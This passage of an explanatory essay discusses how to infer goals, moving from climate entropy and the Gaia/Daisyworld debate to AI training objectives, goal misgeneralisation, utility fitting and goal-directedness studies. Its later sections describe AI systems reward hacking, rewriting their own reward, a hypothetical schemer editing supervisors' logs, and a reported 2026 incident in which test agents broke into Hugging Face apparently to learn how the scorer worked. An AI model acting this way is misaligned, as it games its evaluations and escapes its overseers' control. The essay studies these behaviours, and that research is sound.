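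Supporters also wanted to know why a climate should maximise entropy production. Roderick Dewar offered a derivation in 2003 and extended it in 2005. He started from the rule that, when information is incomplete, one should adopt the most noncommittal probabilities that agree with what one knows, and he applied it to the possible histories of a system instead of its possible states. Tim Tyler cited both papers in the LessWrong discussion. In 2007 Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker reported an error that, they argued, invalidated the 2005 derivation for systems far from equilibrium.

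In 2009 Dewar revised his own view of the principle, tentatively suggesting that it is a method for working out what a set of physical assumptions implies, rather than a law of physics. On this view, if a prediction fails, the fault lies in the assumptions rather than the method. That moves the principle from the explanatory use to the definitional one. A climate scientist can still use it to make predictions that might fail, but they test her assumptions about the planet, such as whether its rotation matters. Axel Kleidon's 2023 review *Working at the limit* takes a more physical approach. It examines the most power the atmosphere could generate from differences in heating, and argues that real winds come close to that limit.

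### Gaia

In the 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things regulate the Earth's air and temperature and so keep the planet fit for life. The sun has become about 30 per cent brighter since the Earth formed, yet the oceans have neither frozen for good nor boiled away.

The strongest form of the Gaia hypothesis, which James Kirchner called "optimising Gaia" in 1989, is that life makes conditions as good as possible for itself. It is hard to see what evidence could count against this, because organisms adapt to the conditions they live in, so most survivors will be suited to whatever conditions exist. But a claim that life holds a particular variable steady by a particular mechanism can be tested.

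Lovelock made predictions of this kind. He reasoned that some compound from living things must carry sulphur from the sea back to the land, and on a voyage in the early 1970s he found dimethyl sulphide, a gas that comes from plankton. The prediction succeeded, but any account of where the sulphur goes would have needed a carrier, so its success is little evidence of regulation. In 1987 he and three colleagues proposed that the gas helps control the climate. Warmer seas would produce more of it, it would help form brighter clouds, and the clouds would cool the sea. Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates reviewed two decades of research in 2011 and argued that the evidence did not support this proposal.

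The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle made a more basic objection in 1981. Natural selection can produce temperature control in animals because those that regulate their temperature better leave more young, but there is no population of Earths from which the badly regulated ones have disappeared. A plankton cell that used energy to cool the planet would have the same problem as Wynne-Edwards's restrained animals, because its neighbours would outbreed it.

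Andrew Watson and Lovelock answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of a planet where black and white daisies grow under a slowly brightening sun. Black daisies absorb sunlight, which warms them and the planet, while white daisies reflect it, which cools both. Both colours grow fastest at 22.5°C and have the same death rate.

Both colours compete for the same bare ground, so they can coexist only if they grow equally fast. That requires the black daisies to be as far above 22.5°C as the white ones are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's settings, black daisies are about 10 degrees warmer than white ones wherever both grow, so the black ones must be at about 27.5°C and the white ones at about 17.5°C, however bright the sun is. If the sun brightens, white daisies spread until both colours return to those temperatures.

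As the sun's output increases by roughly 80 per cent, a bare planet would warm from about 5°C to 51°C, but a planet with both colours of daisy cools from about 26°C to 19°C. Someone who thought of Daisyworld as a thermostat set to 22.5°C would therefore expect the right kind of response but get the details wrong. The daisies' own temperatures stay fixed, and the planet's temperature overcorrects.

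The model shows how regulation could arise without foresight or selection among planets, one of which Doolittle claimed it would need. No daisy sacrifices anything for others, since the colour that cools the planet also cools the daisy. But Watson and Lovelock chose that arrangement, and real organisms often affect the planet in ways unrelated to their own comfort. Watson and Lovelock also fixed the daisies' preferred temperature. When David Robertson and Jennifer Robinson let it evolve in 1998, the regulation disappeared, because the daisies adapted to the warming instead of resisting it. Timothy Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that regulation returns if the daisies can adapt only so far. The model is therefore more useful for showing what needs to be learned about real organisms, such as how far they can adapt and whether their effects on the planet also affect them, than as evidence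 that the Earth regulates itself.

Doolittle later became more sympathetic to Gaia. In 2014 he suggested that selection might work through survival alone, without reproduction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 planets with life, half have stabilising feedbacks and a 90 per cent chance of keeping their life through each billion years, while the other half have a 50 per cent chance. After 4 billion years, about 328 of the stable planets and 31 of the others would still have life, so an observer on a surviving planet would probably be on a stable one. Selection through survival alone could therefore explain why we find stabilising feedbacks on Earth, but it couldn't improve them further, because surviving planets leave no copies with small variations.

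In 2020 Toby Tyrrell tried to separate the effects of feedbacks from those of luck by simulating the climates of 100,000 planets over 3 billion years. He gave each planet random feedbacks, with no tendency to favour life, and ran it 100 times with different chance events. Each planet would have stayed habitable in every run or in none if only feedbacks mattered, and all the planets would have done about equally well if only luck mattered. About 9 per cent stayed habitable at least once, most of those in only a minority of their runs, and a single planet stayed habitable in all 100. The Earth's long record of habitability is therefore some evidence of stabilising feedbacks, but a planet could have such a record even if life had done nothing to keep it habitable.

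## AI agents: what the training objective explains

The people who train an AI system usually write its objective as a formula, whereas natural selection contains no formula for fitness. Suppose a company trains a robot to clear rubbish from a floor, and the training program gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever a sensor in the bin registers a new item. The program computes this reward after every action, so anyone who reads it can state the reward function with certainty.

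The finished robot may not maximise the function it was trained on. It may have learned to put rubbish in the bin, to put any small object in the bin, or to set off the sensor. A visitor who watches it for a week might describe its behaviour with yet another function, such as one that scores how bare the floor is. These all predict the same behaviour while there is only rubbish on the floor and the sensor works. If someone drops a set of keys, a robot that bins small objects will throw them away, but one that recognises rubbish will leave them. If the sensor breaks, only a robot that aims to set it off has a reason to change what it does.

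We therefore have to distinguish three functions: the one in the training code, the one the trained system pursues (if it pursues any), and the one an observer fits to its behaviour. The reward function defines what the training program optimises, but the claim that it also describes the trained system is a hypothesis, which could be false even if the training went exactly as planned.

Language models usually have more than one training objective. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is 1.39 if that probability was a quarter and 0 if it was one. Companies then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as code that passes its tests. When people later use the model, the computer normally calculates neither the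 penalty nor the reward.

### What reward does during training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. The essay is about methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a network directly after it acts. In its simplest form, the rule is

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *α* is the step size, and *R* is the reward. The last term is the direction in which to change *θ* to make action *a* more likely in situation *s*.

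Suppose a simple robot has a single adjustable number, θ, and picks up a can with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, the probability is 0.5. If the robot picks up the can and the reward is 1, a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A reward of 2 would raise the probability to 0.73, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged. The reward only determines how much θ changes. The robot doesn't need to receive it as an input, and once training has stopped, changing the reward function wouldn't affect what the robot does. Similarly, changing the line that calculates the objective function in the square-root program wouldn't affect the program's result.

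Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. He doubts that training will usually produce one. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if those were among the causes. Similarly, if a robot gets reward for binning rubbish after recognising and grabbing it, training strengthens those steps. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward, it may have no reason to press it, especially if it can foresee that doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish.

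Turner argues that a system selected for getting a lot of reward need not seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every training level has one red object and reaching it brings the reward, a system that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. The green balls in Sober's toy raise the same difficulty. Turner adds that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making them pursue it above all else. These examples show that we can't infer a system's goal from what it was selected for, but they don't show that reward is an unlikely goal, since training favours systems that seek reward just as strongly.

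Some learning algorithms provably end up with a policy that maximises reward. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each state and repeatedly passes these values back to neighbouring states. Turner points out that if this described people, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw everyone to it, including those who had never tried it. The proofs don't apply to a learner that explores only part of its world, as a robot must, because trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

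*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is true of a program that predicts the reward from each of several plans and carries out the best one. Turner accepts in his essay that it is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by construction, and a note he added in 2023 limits the essay to methods without such planning. So the dispute is partly about which methods companies will use.

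A robot trained from scratch may not have any thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has already learned about rewards, tests and cheating from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to become a system's main goal unless someone trains for it.

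*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the states an agent acts to bring about and the measure of success from which it learns. Once a system has stopped learning, only the target states still guide its actions. People keep learning while they act, so both influence what they do. The same would be true of a robot that kept learning after its release, so changing its reward function at that stage could change its behaviour.

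### A mouse with two destinations

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that a network can learn something other than the function in its training code. They trained networks to steer a simulated mouse through mazes, with a reward for reaching the cheese. While one network was being trained, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse still navigated competently, but it sometimes ran past the cheese to the top-right corner. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation.

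An observer who had seen only the training mazes could not have told whether the mouse was heading for the cheese or the corner. In the new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so neither goal fully explains its behaviour. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues, including Turner, found that 11 of the 128 channels (groups of units) in one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. By changing the activity in these channels, they could often send the mouse towards a square with no cheese.

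The network was tiny by present standards, and language models train on much more varied material. Variety helps, but designers can vary only the things they think of. In a platform game from the same 2022 study, agents learned to run to the end of each level because the coin was always there. They missed the coin less often if the researchers had moved it in some of the training levels.

### Which motivations training favours

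In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which one of them explained further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. In this model, "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's thinking that drive its actions, are more likely to influence the system after its release if they act in ways that cause training to keep them. This claim is almost as close to a definition as "the fittest survive", and it becomes informative when someone specifies the causes and effects involved. For example, passing a test may raise the reward, which then strengthens whichever pattern led to the pass.

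The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that could produce the behaviour that training most favours. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. Schemers want that influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges pursue a mixture of things that tended to earn reward, such as passing tests and flattering users. During training, all three would cheat on a test whenever cheating earned more reward.

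Suppose a company releases a coding agent that could secretly edit the logs its supervisors read. If the agent is a kludge, it may go on writing code that only works for the tests, but it has no particular reason to touch the logs. If it seeks reward, it will edit them when it expects that to improve its score. If it is a schemer, it might edit them even if that lowered its score, as long as it became harder to replace. The function in the training code is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't explain these differences.

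People often call all such cheating "reward hacking", which hides the difference. Writing answers into a program so that it passes the tests is an unintended way of earning reward, and any of the three might do it. Rewriting the reward function is better evidence that a system seeks reward itself. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024, researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, then gave it the chance to alter its own reward, which it did in well under 1 per cent of trials. This is some evidence that the model didn't strongly desire reward, though a model that did might also leave its reward alone if it expected someone to notice. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive either, because "to get a high reward" can be a loose way of saying "to do this well".

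The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which may be the main influence on its motives. It also predicts that once AI systems can remember more and communicate better with one another, their motives will change after release, as human motives have changed through culture.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, we should ask what sort of character would behave in the way the training rewards. For example, if training rewards a model for cheating on programming tests, the model might learn only to cheat on such tests, or it might take on the character of a cheat and also lie about where it found a quotation. Researchers could look for that wider dishonesty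 in tasks that were not part of the training.

### Utilities that fit a model's choices

Instead of starting from the training code, researchers can fit a function to what a model chooses. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, for many pairs of outcomes, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μₓ with variance σₓ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

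Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of a half. The model should prefer the best to the middle one 84 per cent of the time, and the middle one to the worst equally often. It should prefer the best to the worst 98 per cent of the time. If the observer worked out the utilities without using that last pair, the 98 per cent figure is a prediction that could be wrong.

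Mazeika's team reported that such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, a loop that random choices would produce in a quarter of all sets of three options. Nobody had written these utilities into the training code, and some of them were unwelcome. For instance, models appeared to value the lives of people in some countries more than those in others.

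Critics questioned whether this ranking reflected the models' preferences or the way the questions were asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that forcing a model to choose can create an apparent preference, and that the result depended on whether the model could answer that it valued the lives equally. If a fitted utility changes when someone rewords the question, it may still predict answers to the original questions, but we can learn little else from it. Even if the answers were stable, the model might not act on them. Researchers could test this by giving the model a task such as allocating medical supplies, without asking which outcome it prefers, and checking whether the same utilities predict what it does.

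### Ability and effort

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it isn't using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier measures, including MacDermott's, tend to run these together. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Here the goal comes from the user's instructions, and the score is

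(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model gets three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are typically off by about 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, that is an error of 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2 centimetres.

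To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that accurately. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres. If a model's simulated towers average 17 centimetres and its actual towers average 16, it scores 0.5 because it achieved half the predicted gain over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its actual towers are as high on average as the simulated ones.

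Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three other tasks. In another, the model had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height. The environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements, although they had taken more when their only job was to estimate a height. Urging the models to try harder helped only a little.

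These results show that predicting a model's behaviour from the goal in its instructions can overestimate how well it will do, even when it has each of the necessary skills. They don't clearly show a lack of motivation, because combining those skills may be a further skill that the model lacks. A cook who can make each of three dishes may still burn one when making all three at once. The researchers did find that the shortfall was different from the decline in performance that comes with longer texts. To test for the further skill, they could remind a model to take ten measurements just before it chose its blocks. If its towers then reached the simulated height, it was already able to build them.

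Rajcic and Søgaard accept that allowing for ability might deal with some of their awkward cases, such as a stone that "craves" cheese. A stone can do no better than it would at random, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

The researchers ran their tests in March and April 2025. They excluded models that reason at length before acting because those models kept generating made-up replies from the environment. The scores therefore don't show how well current systems perform, although the same method could be used to test them.

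### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, we might expect its mistakes to go the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The study defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

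In programming tasks, a model's code scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails. If the code passes a test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). The table shows the averages for three hypothetical models, each scored on two tests.

| Model's results | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
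| Always passes one test, always fails the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each test nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The most reliable of the three is also the most incoherent, because its failures, though few, are almost all inconsistent. A rise in incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic overall.

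Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones but about as accurate, so neither difficulty nor reliability can fully explain the result. But an attempt may be long because the reasoning has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every case except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself is not the cause.

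Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers also helped, since averaging four cuts the variance to a quarter, but an agent that has acted in the world usually can't go back and average four attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence counts against some simple goals, such as always giving a particular wrong answer. But a consistent mistake doesn't have to come from a goal. A model that always gives the wrong capital of Australia may just have the wrong fact. A steady goal can also produce varied results. If a thief steals something different from every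 house, his consistency score depends on whether the observer records what he takes or only that he steals.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what its designers intended. They assume the second gap was negligible in these tasks, where the right answers were clear. But they worry that it could dominate as models improve if designers have written down the wrong objective. A model that followed that objective perfectly would then make very coherent mistakes.

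They also trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate an optimiser, a hand-written program that moved step by step towards the bottom of a mathematical bowl. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in some directions as in others. The networks learned to predict each step from the current position, both written as digits. When they then had to continue from their own predictions, larger networks got closer to the bottom. But bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so their remaining errors became more incoherent. The paper suggests that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

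However, the training code scored these networks on copying digits, not on how close they got to the bottom. Small copying errors can add up and take a network off course, and a network rewarded for reaching the bottom might learn to correct them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about imitation than about systems trained by reinforcement learning to get results.

The paper makes the broader claim that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose state changes according to a rule, so the square-root program is both a dynamical system and an optimiser. Hägele and colleagues argue that systems that optimise a fixed function are a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems, and that we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But systems that write grammatical English are also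 a tiny fraction, and training produces them because it isn't a random draw from all possible systems.

A better reason to think that pre-training alone doesn't make a model optimise its own training function is that the model can't influence the text it is trained on. The next word comes from the collection of texts whatever the model predicts, so the model can't lower its future penalties by steering the text towards something easy to predict, such as one word repeated for ever. Reinforcement learning does reward models for where their words and actions lead, and the Sokoban networks show that it can produce internal plans. More capable models have since replaced all those in the study, so its measurements don't establish what share of today's systems' mistakes are consistent.

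### A motive inferred from records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that the goal was to steal solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded from records of the agents' actions and writing that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Either goal would explain the break-in. To tell which is right, investigators would need to run the same models in situations where they could get solutions or information about the scorer, but not both. METR could not run the main model involved. It has also called for experiments that remove parts of the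 training data to find out which parts lead to such behaviour.
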